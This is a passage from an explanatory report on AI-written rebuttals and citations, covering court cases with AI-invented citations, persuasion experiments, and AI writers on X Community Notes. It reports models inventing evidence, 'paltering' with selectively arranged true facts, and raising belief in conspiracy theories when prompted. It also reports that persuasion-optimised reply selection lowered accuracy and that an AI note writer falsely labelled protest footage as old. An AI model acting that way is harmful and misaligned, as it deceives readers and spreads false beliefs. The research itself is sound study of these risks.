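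The other case was a suit against Nevada brothels in which lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, represented the plaintiff. Masnick (2026), in *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases*, quotes at length from the order by the federal judge, Andrew Gordon. A local lawyer working with the group used AI to write a motion asking the court to reconsider an earlier ruling. One of the defendants, Bistro, replied that some of the cited sources didn't exist, some quotations were invented and some cases didn't support the statements they were cited for. The plaintiff's lawyers dismissed these objections as quibbling and filed a reply with misquotations of its own, which Bistro also reported.

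About a month later, the lawyers filed an amended motion. According to the passages quoted from the order, it cited a nonexistent case, *Cross*, and cited a real case, *Marcum*, for a point that case doesn't address. Masnick's headline says the correction contained "more fake cases", but those passages identify only one. *Cross* and *Marcum* were both central to the argument that Nevada law treats a contract obtained through threats as void from the start, not merely open to cancellation. At the hearing, an NCOSE lawyer maintained that the argument stood without the two cases. The plaintiff's new local lawyer then admitted that he could find no existing Nevada law that supported it.

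The citations had therefore made a legal claim look established when no known authority supported it. Bistro pointed out the errors twice, but NCOSE's lawyers told the court they had never read the brief in which Bistro first listed them. Gordon struck the filings, denied the motion and ordered NCOSE and the local lawyer's firm to pay Bistro's legal fees.

Corrections can also fail in court filings. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a trademark case in which opposing counsel found 13 invented citations and invented quotations attributed to eight real cases. The lawyer responsible then submitted more false citations, including some in the response to the court's order to explain the first ones.

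### Errors that opponents missed

Opponents sometimes miss even invented cases. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), the defendant asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration and cited several cases that didn't exist. The plaintiff's lawyer didn't mention this in the response. The court discovered the problem when it looked up the cases, and it asked the defendant's lawyer to explain citing them and the plaintiff's lawyer to explain not noticing. In a January opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) credited the judge's legal staff with finding the invented citations in another brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal court in Delaware also found false authorities itself.

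A lawyer who expects to win on other grounds may not look up every case the other side cites, and checking costs the client money. The judge therefore serves as a second check. But if the opponent and the court both miss an invented case, there is no record of the mistake, so nobody can calculate what share opponents catch.

The known cases give only a minimum count of filings with AI-invented material. The law firm Joseph Hollander, on an undated page, puts the number of reported filings at "well over 1,000" and rising. Far more filings are written with AI. Brinsa cites a Stanford estimate that about a third of the complaints lawyers filed in Santa Clara County, California, in 2026 showed signs of AI assistance, up from about 5 percent in 2024. Many of those may contain no errors.

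Counts of invented cases also leave out some misattribution. *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* quotes a ruling in which the court listed only citations that were completely made up. The court excluded real cases on the right topic whose holdings the filing had "completely mischaracterized", though it called such citations grossly misleading and perhaps deserving of sanctions. The choice is understandable, since nobody can defend a nonexistent case as a matter of interpretation, but an official list of errors can therefore omit those that are hardest to spot.

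### Sanctions and rules

Penalties vary, and a lawyer's response to being caught can matter as much as the original error. An Oregon law firm that cited two invented cases avoided sanctions because it promptly admitted the mistake and took steps to remedy it, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). By contrast, a federal judge in Ohio held two lawyers in contempt for repeated violations, imposed $7,500 in sanctions and referred them for discipline, according to Mealey's *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To ‘Most Egregious’ Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026).

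Some courts make the offending side pay for the opponent's checking. In *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual Personal Insurance Company* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri awarded the opponent the legal fees that the errors had caused and imposed a further $1,000, payable to the court. Such awards matter for the theory behind adversarial checking because an opponent may be more willing to read 20 cases if it can recover the cost.

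Every lawyer who signs a brief can be held responsible for false citations in it. According to FindLaw, when Lexos Media sued Overstock.com for infringement, Overstock's lawyers reported that a Lexos brief contained nonexistent quotations and misrepresented cases. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who had signed for Lexos had violated Rule 11, though it released one from further sanctions.

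Many courts have also issued orders about AI in advance. An undated count by the law firm Ropes & Gray listed six that prohibited its use, 224 that required disclosure or verification and 522 that advised caution. Under a disclosure rule, the opponent learns where to look, but no one has to read the cases. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI*, issued in a 2025 case after a party had cited false authorities, went further by requiring a sworn statement that each authority was accurate and supported the point it was cited for. The second part of that statement covers misattribution, which a search for the case name would miss.

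Judges can make the same mistakes. Brinsa describes a bill introduced in New York in November 2026 that would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly rely on fabricated authority in a ruling. The bill also covers materially false descriptions of real decisions.

### What opponents find, and what gets past them

The debate experiments measured how often judges reached the right answer, but none planted false citations and counted how many the opponent caught. Court records show many false citations that were caught, but they give no reliable count of those that were missed. Neither source therefore gives the catch rate needed for the calculation at the start of this section.

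Courts have some clear advantages over AI debates. A judge in court can open every cited case, while the judges in the story and COVID-19 debates had to rely on what the debaters chose to quote. Lawyers also risk fines and their reputations, but the models faced no comparable penalty. But a model can read a long document in seconds, so time should limit an AI opponent much less than a human one. The debaters in these experiments were GPT-4o and other older models. Newer models are probably better at finding faults, but they may also be better at defending a false answer.

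Invented cases are the easiest fault for an opponent to prove. At a minute per search, a lawyer could check in 20 minutes whether 20 cited cases exist. Legal databases are nearly complete, so failing to find a case in them is stronger evidence that it was invented than failing to find an article in a scholarly database.

Catching a misdescribed case takes longer because someone has to read the decision. At half an hour per decision, 20 cases would take ten hours. The lawyers in the Leiske, NCOSE and Overstock disputes did this work, so lawyers do sometimes catch misdescriptions. AI research tools could speed this up, but the ones in the Stanford study sometimes cited cases that didn't support their answers. A lawyer who checks one tool's work with another may therefore repeat the error.

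Slanted readings are harder to rebut because the opponent can't prove them false by producing the text. If a ruling contains one sentence that favors one side and another that favors the other, a lawyer may legitimately emphasize the helpful one. The opponent can quote the other sentence, and the judge then has to decide which matters more. The detective debates suggest that length, jargon or a confident early framing can influence that decision even when the facts are the same.

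Omissions are even harder for an opponent to catch. The debater in the New Zealand example had the missing text, but an opponent who starts with only the rebuttal must repeat the research to find what was left out. The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to disclose any controlling authority they know to be directly against their client's position if the other side hasn't. A model told to rebut a claim has no such duty unless its developer or user gives it one.

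## How cited evidence persuades readers

Most readers of a rebuttal have no one to check its sources for them, so their beliefs depend on how the text itself affects them. Experiments on persuasion by language models mostly find that factual claims account for much of the persuasive effect. The largest of these experiments varied what the model said but not whether it linked to a source, so it did not measure the effect of the citation itself.

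### Measuring persuasion and accuracy

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues. Across three experiments, 42,357 UK adults took part a total of 76,977 times. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and ten messages with a model trying to persuade them, and rated the statements again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

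Each model also received one of eight instructions at random. One was to use plenty of facts and evidence, and others were to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or listen carefully before arguing. The most basic was to be as persuasive as possible.

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 fact-checkable claims from more than 91,000 conversations to measure the information density of each. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted scores above 50 as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers independently assessed 198 of the messages. Their claim counts correlated with the models' at 0.87 and their accuracy ratings at 0.84, which is close enough to compare conditions. The ratings measure factual accuracy, not whether a source supports the claim.

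### More claims, more persuasion and less accuracy

The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points on average. The basic instruction moved them by 8.3 points, and moral appeals and careful listening did worse than that. Tailoring the argument to the participant's views or background added less than half a point. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion (95 percent interval 0.23 to 0.38).

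This slope of 0.30 points per claim explains differences between conditions better than it explains persuasion as a whole. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims and moved people by 9.4 points, of which the claims would account for only 1.7. Conversations with the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction contained 22.5 claims and moved people by an estimated 15.9 points. The 16.9 extra claims would account for 5.1 of the 6.5 extra points.

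The researchers estimated that information density explained 44 percent of the variability in persuasion across all their conditions, and 75 percent among models that commercial developers had post-trained (trained further to turn a text predictor into an assistant). Both figures describe differences between experimental conditions, not why one reader changes their mind and another doesn't.

Overall, 81 percent of the claims counted as accurate, but accuracy was lower in the most persuasive conditions. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78 to 62 percent. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. In the most persuasive combinations, 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.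 Those conversations also contained four times as many claims, so a participant would have seen about seven inaccurate claims instead of one.

A posted rebuttal would probably persuade less than these conversations did. When participants read a 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, their views moved by 6.1 and 6.9 points respectively, about three points less than in conversation. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained. The participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have such dense political conversations.

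### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence in favor of machine-written rebuttals comes from experiments that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and a model responded to those reasons. Belief fell by an unusually large amount, 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in two comparisons, and the effect remained two months later.

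The claims in such conversations are mostly accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used a model with web search to check standard GPT-4o's arguments against conspiracy theories. The checking model rated 4.5 percent of the substantive claims as false.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the original experiment, changing one feature at a time to find out why these conversations work.

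| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| The model is told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The model is told to be brief | 13.8 |
| Participants know that the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants are told that it is a debate | 11.9 |
| The model is told not to use evidence or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the original. The model still told participants that the theory was false, but it used analogies, stories and sympathy for the people affected by the events. It made fewer than one specific empirical claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The instruction removed logic, named sources and precise detail along with the facts, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

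The brief version suggests that the choice of claims matters more than the number. Its replies were about half as long and contained 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. If each claim were worth 0.30 points, as in the political experiments, losing 8.5 claims would have weakened the effect by about 2.6 points. But the estimated effect was 2.7 points stronger, with a 95 percent credible interval from 1.5 points weaker to 6.9 stronger. The model had mostly cut friendly remarks and kept its evidence against the participant's reasons.

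A second experiment, with GPT-5.2, also tested a single message that answered the participant's reasons, which is much closer to a posted rebuttal than a conversation is. The message lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated topic. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that a model also reduced belief in theories that had only just appeared, after two crisis events. In one of the two experiments, though, the conversation didn't make people less inclined to see a conspiracy behind a later mass shooting.

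Most participants in these studies still believed their theory to some degree after an accurate rebuttal. In the original version of the conversation, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6, and 16.5 percent of those who had leaned toward the theory ended up leaning against it. With GPT-5.2, 23 percent did. That is a large effect for one short conversation.

### Talking people into them

The same method can spread false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and their co-authors asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The first three experiments used GPT-4o with different safeguards.

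| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | False claims (for / against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at refuting them. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior rose from 49 to 99 percent after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. Participants in the first experiment also rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.1 compared with 3.8 out of 5) and as providing more information that was new to them.

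The accuracy instruction helped partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. This happened in about 15 percent of those conversations, and belief fell by 14.4 points in them. When the model did promote the theory, its effect was 64 percent of the standard model's. It persuaded people by emphasizing suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true statements side by side so that they implied something false. The researchers call this "paltering", which is the conversational equivalent of selective citation.

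A fourth experiment tested newer models with a prompt that allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. A low score for promoting falsehoods can therefore reflect a model's unwillingness more than its inability.

Automated tests of persuasiveness also give conflicting results. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine such tests on 15 models, and seven different models came first in at least one. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in two tests and last in another. Among the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.25. Some models refused certain tasks but not others, which lowered agreement by about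 a quarter.

Two results are more reassuring. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, participants came to believe the theory less than they had at the start. The participant whose belief in aircraft spraying had reached 99 percent dropped to 10 percent. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory and said whether they would share it. The share who would post in favor of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after a model argued against it and rose by at most 8.8 points after a model argued for it. Nobody actually posted anything, so these figures measure only intentions, but people seem to be more careful about what they share than about what they believe.

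### Why accuracy falls as persuasion rises

Hackenburg and colleagues did not find that false claims are more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once they took the total number of claims into account. Because a writer who can invent evidence can invent exactly what the argument needs, they also tested fabrication directly by telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Persuasion didn't rise, but the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims went up by only 2.5 percentage points. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped to run the study, writes in *How do AI models persuade?* that the findings don't imply that inaccurate claims persuade better.

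The conspiracy experiments varied accuracy much more, and their results depend on which side the model argued. GPT-4o without safeguards made more than twice as many false claims as the standard version when arguing against the theories, but was no more persuasive. When the model argued for the theories, the instruction to be accurate cut both its false claims and its persuasive effect by more than half. Making up evidence may therefore help mainly when the conclusion is false and most of the true evidence is against it.

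Even that is uncertain, because the accuracy instruction may also have made the model argue less forcefully. Among the standard model's conversations in favor of a theory, the most accurate quarter raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average. The newer models with the most false claims were not the most persuasive either. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by more than Gemini 3 Pro, though only 41 percent of its claims in favor of the theories were false, compared with 89 percent of Gemini's.

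AISI suggests that models run out of reliable facts as they make more claims and then fall back on weaker ones. Nobody has tested this directly. If AISI is right, accuracy should decline over the course of a conversation, and sooner on obscure subjects. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o made 12.6 substantive claims per conversation, and still made 12.0 when instructed to be accurate, so it apparently had true material that it hadn't been using. This suggests that models don't run short of facts within the first dozen claims. They could still run short before 25 claims, the number at which the political conversations were least accurate.

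Training that rewards persuasion without checking facts could also be responsible. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change a participant's mind. The system then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. For the two Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points. It also added about one claim per conversation, so the effect of selecting replies is hard to separate from the effect of making more claims.

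The difference was larger between two versions of GPT-4o released about seven months apart. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained them, so the comparison doesn't show that training for persuasion caused the drop. Training also can't be the whole explanation, because instructing models to use facts lowered accuracy without any further training.

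The evidence suggests that instructions or training push models to make more claims without pushing them equally to be accurate. Adding pressure for accuracy reduces persuasion only slightly when the conclusion is true. GPT-4o lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 11.0 points with an instruction to be accurate and 12.9 points without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

### When the truth has an advantage

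True and false arguments about politics or conspiracy theories are hard to compare because they differ in more than their truth. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with one right and one wrong answer. Participants answered all 30 and rated their confidence, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually GPT-4.5, which argued for an assigned answer.

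In the last conversation of the first experiment, participants discussed a question on which they had little confidence. The model persuaded them 76 percent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 82 percent when it argued for the wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers later combined the conversations, from all four experiments, in which the adviser's record couldn't have affected the comparison. Among people who initially disagreed with the model, it persuaded 81 percent when it was right and 71 percent when it was wrong.

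The size of this advantage depended on how sure people were. For someone who began 50 percent confident, the model was about 1 percentage point more likely to succeed when it was right. For someone who began 90 percent confident, the difference was about 17 points, mostly because people who were confident and correct were hard to talk out of their answer. Readers are therefore least protected on subjects they know little about, where they are also most likely to need a rebuttal's evidence.

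Confidence only partly protected participants from being persuaded. In the third experiment, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to the final question, which the participant had already answered correctly with 95 percent confidence on average. Afterwards, only 71 percent of participants still gave the right answer. Conversations changed 42 percent of answers, compared with 17 percent for a hint that stated the wrong answer without giving reasons.

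Arguments also gave people something to evaluate. In earlier rounds, among participants who never learned the correct answers, conversations persuaded 81 percent of those who disagreed with the model when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. Bare hints persuaded 25 percent when the model was right and 32 percent when it was wrong. Each adviser in those rounds was either always right or always wrong, so some of the gap between the two conversation figures could reflect the adviser's record.

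An adviser's record of accuracy seems to have mattered only when participants could see it. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser that had always been right persuaded 67 percent of them on the final question, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21 percent. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. People who read rebuttals rarely get such feedback, and a citation could provide it only if they look at the source.

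In the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65 percent of the time when arguing for the right answer and 33 percent when arguing for the wrong one, a wider gap than GPT-5's 78 and 63 percent. People often struggled to explain even a correct answer, while the model could usually argue fluently for either. Most participants in the first three experiments were psychology students answering puzzle-like questions, so the exact rates may not carry over to public disputes.

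### What the citation adds

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how links affect trust. In March 2024, 303 people each asked ten questions of their own choosing and rated how much they trusted the answers. The researchers shortened ChatGPT's answers to three sentences and showed them with no citations, one or five. Some participants got links from a web search on the answer's text, while others got links found for other people's questions.

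Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random links. Random links raised trust less than relevant ones, so some participants evidently noticed that the links were irrelevant. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

The software took the relevant links from the top search results after ChatGPT had written the answer, and nobody checked whether those pages supported it, so the links may not have been faithful citations. The experiment therefore compared links that looked appropriate, as misattributed citations usually do, with links that didn't.

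Participants checked the citations on only just under 10 percent of the answers that had any (193 of 1,976), though 42 percent of those who saw citations checked at least once. Checking meant moving the mouse over the citation number to display the web address, so the share who opened and read a page was probably lower still. People who checked also trusted the answer less, but the experiment can't show whether doubt led them to check or the address gave them a reason to doubt.

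The evidence on whether citing sources changes readers' beliefs, rather than just their trust in an answer, is indirect. In *Just the Facts*, a model rated how much each conversation relied on various strategies. Each standard deviation of greater reliance on sources and expert opinion was associated with a 3.2-point drop in belief, on top of 4.9 points for facts and reasoned rebuttal. The researchers didn't assign these strategies separately, so something else about the conversations could explain the difference. The category for sources and expert opinion also included statements about expert consensus and suggestions for further reading.

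Jones and colleagues found instead that models that appealed to authority were less likely to succeed. The association was no longer significant once they accounted for other features of the conversation. Models also appealed to authority more often when the participant disagreed with them, so the lower success rate may simply reflect harder cases.

A direct test would give readers the same rebuttal with faithful citations, misattributed ones or none, and measure what they believed afterwards. None of these experiments did that. Ding and colleagues do show that a link can raise trust without anyone reading the source. If one reader in ten looks at the address, those readers might catch a random link but would probably miss a misattributed one, because finding the error requires opening the page and comparing it with the claim.

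## Machine-written corrections on social media

X (formerly Twitter) shows short corrections with links under some posts through a program called Community Notes. Volunteers wrote all of the notes until September 2025, when AI systems began writing them too. By mid-2026, AI wrote about half of the notes that the public saw. Unlike most machine-written rebuttals, these notes go to a vote before publication, which protects readers from a bad citation only if the voters notice it.

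### How a note gets published

Contributors propose notes and rate each other's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Under simple majority voting, the larger political camp could publish whatever notes it liked, so the algorithm looks for agreement among people who usually disagree. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes its core, which predicts each rating as a sum:

Predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

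A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The software estimates the other terms from the ratings, including each rater's viewpoint, which usually reflects political leaning. If one side rates a note helpful and the other doesn't, the viewpoint term accounts for the split and the note's helpfulness score stays low. The score rises when both sides rate the note helpful, because differences in viewpoint can't explain their agreement. X publishes a note when its helpfulness score reaches 0.40, its own viewpoint score is between -0.5 and 0.5, and several other conditions hold.

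The algorithm also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero:

Helpfulness score = average support × *k* ÷ (*k* + 8.97)

Here *k* is the number of ratings, and average support is the mean of those ratings after subtracting the other terms. A note with average support of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with 0.5 needs 36. Many notes never get that many ratings. Only about 9 percent of notes reach the public, on average 26 hours after the post appeared.

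Neither formula has a term for whether the source supports the note. Raters can add tags such as "good sources" or "incorrect", but a misattribution lowers the helpfulness score only if raters notice it and rate the note lower.

### Entry tests for AI writers

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe how X's own team lets outside developers connect AI writers to the program. X labels the resulting notes as AI-generated, and human contributors still rate them. Before an AI account can submit notes for rating, its 50 most recent trial notes must pass three tests:

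1. At least 95 percent must have links that load.
2. A classifier must clear at least 98 percent of harassment and abuse.
3. A model called ClaimOpinion predicts whether raters will like each note, based on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30 percent must score above the weakest fifth of published notes, and no more than 30 percent may score below the weakest twentieth.

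The link test allows at most two failures in 50 notes, so it should catch a writer that often invents web addresses. It would not catch a writer that cites a study of bus fares for a claim about collisions. Like other checks that rely on status codes, it can also pass some missing pages. Miller and colleagues don't attribute any failures to this test. Of the 65 accounts that started the process, 13 never submitted 50 notes, five failed the ClaimOpinion test, 15 passed but never published a note for rating, and 32 passed and published at least one.

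Once admitted, an AI writer gets a daily quota that depends on its ratings:

Hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) ÷ all notes counted

A writer with a 10 percent hit rate can submit 50 notes a day, and one with a 20 percent hit rate can submit 500. The quota discourages spam, but it also forces developers who want more reach to optimize for approval.

### What X's own writer checks

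The most productive AI writer is X's own Community Writer, which has to pass the same tests as the others. It drafts notes with two versions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. One, CN Grok, has extra training on what raters found helpful. Both can search the web, open pages and decline to write if they can't find adequate sources.

Three filters then screen the notes, each essentially by forecasting whether raters will approve them. The Helpfulness Rejector predicts approval directly. The Recent Context Rejector compares each draft with the last 100 successful notes and the last 100 that failed, to avoid repeating mistakes. After submission, another model monitors the incoming ratings and deletes notes that seem likely to fail.

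The Screenshot Rejector comes closest to checking whether a cited source supports the note. It runs only on posts with images or video, where a model compares screenshots of the post with full-page screenshots of each cited source. If a note claims that a video is old footage taken out of context, the source must show exactly the same footage. A draft that fails gets three more attempts and must pass all of them. Miller and colleagues don't report how often this filter is right.

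The filters remove most drafts. Of the posts for which it had drafted a note, the Community Writer submitted one on 28 percent of those that users flagged most and 12 percent of those in the largest and least selective group.

### From a tenth of notes to half

The AI share of published notes grew quickly. The early figures in the table come from Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) and the news site Indicator. The May figure comes from Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* (2026), and the June figure from Miller and colleagues.

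| Period | Writers | Share of published notes |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Eight AI accounts | 5–10% |
| December 2025 | All AI accounts | 11% |
| Early January 2026 | All AI accounts | About 18% |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% |
| 2–29 June 2026 | X's Community Writer alone | 52% |

*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X runs the six dominant AI writers, whereas Indicator described the people behind the AI accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. Miller and colleagues write that the Community Writer uses several accounts, so some of the eight accounts that Indicator counted may have been X's. A recurring fault in the Community Writer could affect many corrections, since it wrote published notes for more than 3,000 posts in four weeks.

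AI writers mostly seem to add notes rather than replace human ones. In June, 42 percent of posts with a published note had no note proposed by a human, and 30 percent had none proposed by an AI.

### How raters judge AI notes

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok 4 Fast gathered evidence from the web and from X, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes for rating, and the researchers compared them with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts. In total, 42,521 people gave 108,169 ratings.

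Raters with moderate views scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, which averaged about 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was nearly as large among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. It was also small when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. The two ratings were equal in 71 percent of those comparisons, while the AI note was rated higher in 15.8 percent and the human note in 13.2 percent.

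*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers far more notes. It compares 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts with 392,451 human notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. In the table, the percentages for "good sources" are shares of favorable ratings, and those for the other tags are shares of unfavorable ratings. The two studies calculated these percentages slightly differently.

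| Measure | Li and Bakker: AI / human | Purnell: AI / human |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 13.1% / 18.0% | 18.0% / 8.9% |
| Rejected as not helpful | 1.1% / 4.1% | 2.3% / 4.1% |
| Links per note | 1.5 / 1.2 | 2.2 / 1.4 |
| Tagged "good sources" | 58.2% / 51.2% | 59.2% / 53.6% |
| Tagged "incorrect" | 24.0% / 22.6% | 31.9% / 31.6% |
| Tagged "not needed" | 36.6% / 25.7% | 50.6% / 42.4% |

The comparisons of publication rates give opposite results, and neither is fair. Li and Bakker's AI writer started late because X offers posts to AI writers only after enough users have flagged them. On posts with both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came first, and human notes had a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored slightly higher than human notes (0.21 compared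 with 0.18). The difference between how many AI and human notes would then have been published could be due to chance.

Purnell's comparison favors the AI accounts because they write about posts that users have already flagged, while people write about anything. Also, in 17.6 percent of the human notes, the writer stated that the post was not misleading. X never publishes such notes, however good their ratings, as Wack and Warren (2026) explain in *Fact-check?*. Leaving them out raises the human publication rate from 8.9 to about 10.9 percent. Purnell also reports that, among notes with a final verdict, raters approved 88.8 percent of the AI notes and 68.5 percent of the human notes. The "not misleading" notes lower this human figure too, because X can reject them but can't publish them.

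The tags are more consistent. Raters praised the sources of AI notes more often than those of human notes, but called the two kinds of notes incorrect about equally often. AI notes also had fewer unfavorable ratings in Purnell's data, so about 10 percent of all their ratings included the "incorrect" tag, compared with 11 percent for human notes. The tags don't measure factual accuracy, because a rater can be wrong about whether a note is incorrect or object to it for political reasons.

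The clearest weakness of AI notes is correcting things that need no correction. In one of Purnell's examples, an AI writer accurately identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. In another, an AI writer pointed out that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, though the post was about what people had discussed there. Such notes could have perfect citations and still fail as rebuttals, because they don't answer anything the post claimed.

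### Better websites, but not necessarily better support

Li and Bakker also looked up the cited websites in Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets. On its 0-to-5 scale for factual reporting, sources in AI notes averaged 3.48 and those in human notes 3.21. The ratings covered only 58 percent of the links in AI notes and 38 percent of those in human notes. Social media accounted for 29 percent of the unrated links in AI notes and 42 percent of those in human notes. A second set of ratings showed the same pattern. Human writers linked to X in 18.7 percent of their notes, compared with 4.2 percent for the AI writer. They cited Grok in 2.6 percent of their notes.

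These ratings apply to whole websites. An AI note that cites a Reuters article for a claim the article doesn't contain would still raise the average. Conversely, a link to X may be the best evidence of what someone posted there.

None of these studies of AI notes compared the notes with the pages they cite. Miller and colleagues measured approval, speed and views, and Purnell counted links and tags. *GitSearch* (Singh, Jaidka and Kan, 2026) uses a judge model to score AI notes, but the judge compares their facts with those in a human-written note, so an AI note could score well with an irrelevant link. Li and Bakker found that raters chose the tag "irrelevant sources" in 15.9 percent of unfavorable ratings for both AI and human-written notes. This suggests AI notes are no worse in this respect, if raters open the links.

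The missing test would take fairly little work. X releases all notes and ratings, and Purnell's data alone include 5,673 published AI notes. Someone could draw 400 of these at random, open every link and apply the support checks described earlier. The resulting rate would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

### People correcting AI drafts

In February 2026, X began letting contributors suggest changes to notes that Grok had drafted. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analyzed 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts from the first three months. Both the final version and the best version of a note scored higher on average than the first draft, and notes with more revisions improved more.

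Only 7.3 percent of suggestions criticized the sources. Grok adopted 37.7 percent of these, compared with 31.3 percent of editorial suggestions and 1.2 percent of value judgments. Adopting suggestions that challenged the main claim, concerned the program's policies or improved the formatting was associated with significantly higher ratings, but adopting source criticism was not. That analysis covered only 285 revisions, so it could have missed a real effect. If the result holds, training a model on ratings would do little to teach it to fix poor citations.

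Raters approved only 1.8 percent of the collaborative notes for publication, compared with 14.1 percent of notes written by AI alone and 9.0 percent of those written by people alone. A shortage of raters probably explains much of the low approval rate. The collaborative notes had a median of five raters each, and only 41 percent of those who rated a first version returned to rate the second.

### The "No Kings" note

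In October 2025, large crowds joined the "No Kings" protests in American cities. The broadcaster MSNBC posted a video of the crowd in Boston. An AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note stating that the footage was from 2017. NewsGuard and the BBC confirmed that the video was from the October protest.

The note never won approval, so the rating system worked as intended. But contributors can see proposed notes, and some shared screenshots. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Senator Ted Cruz based a post on the screenshots and later deleted it, and other people publicly accused MSNBC of manipulation. The AI writer eventually issued a correction that included a picture of its mistaken note.

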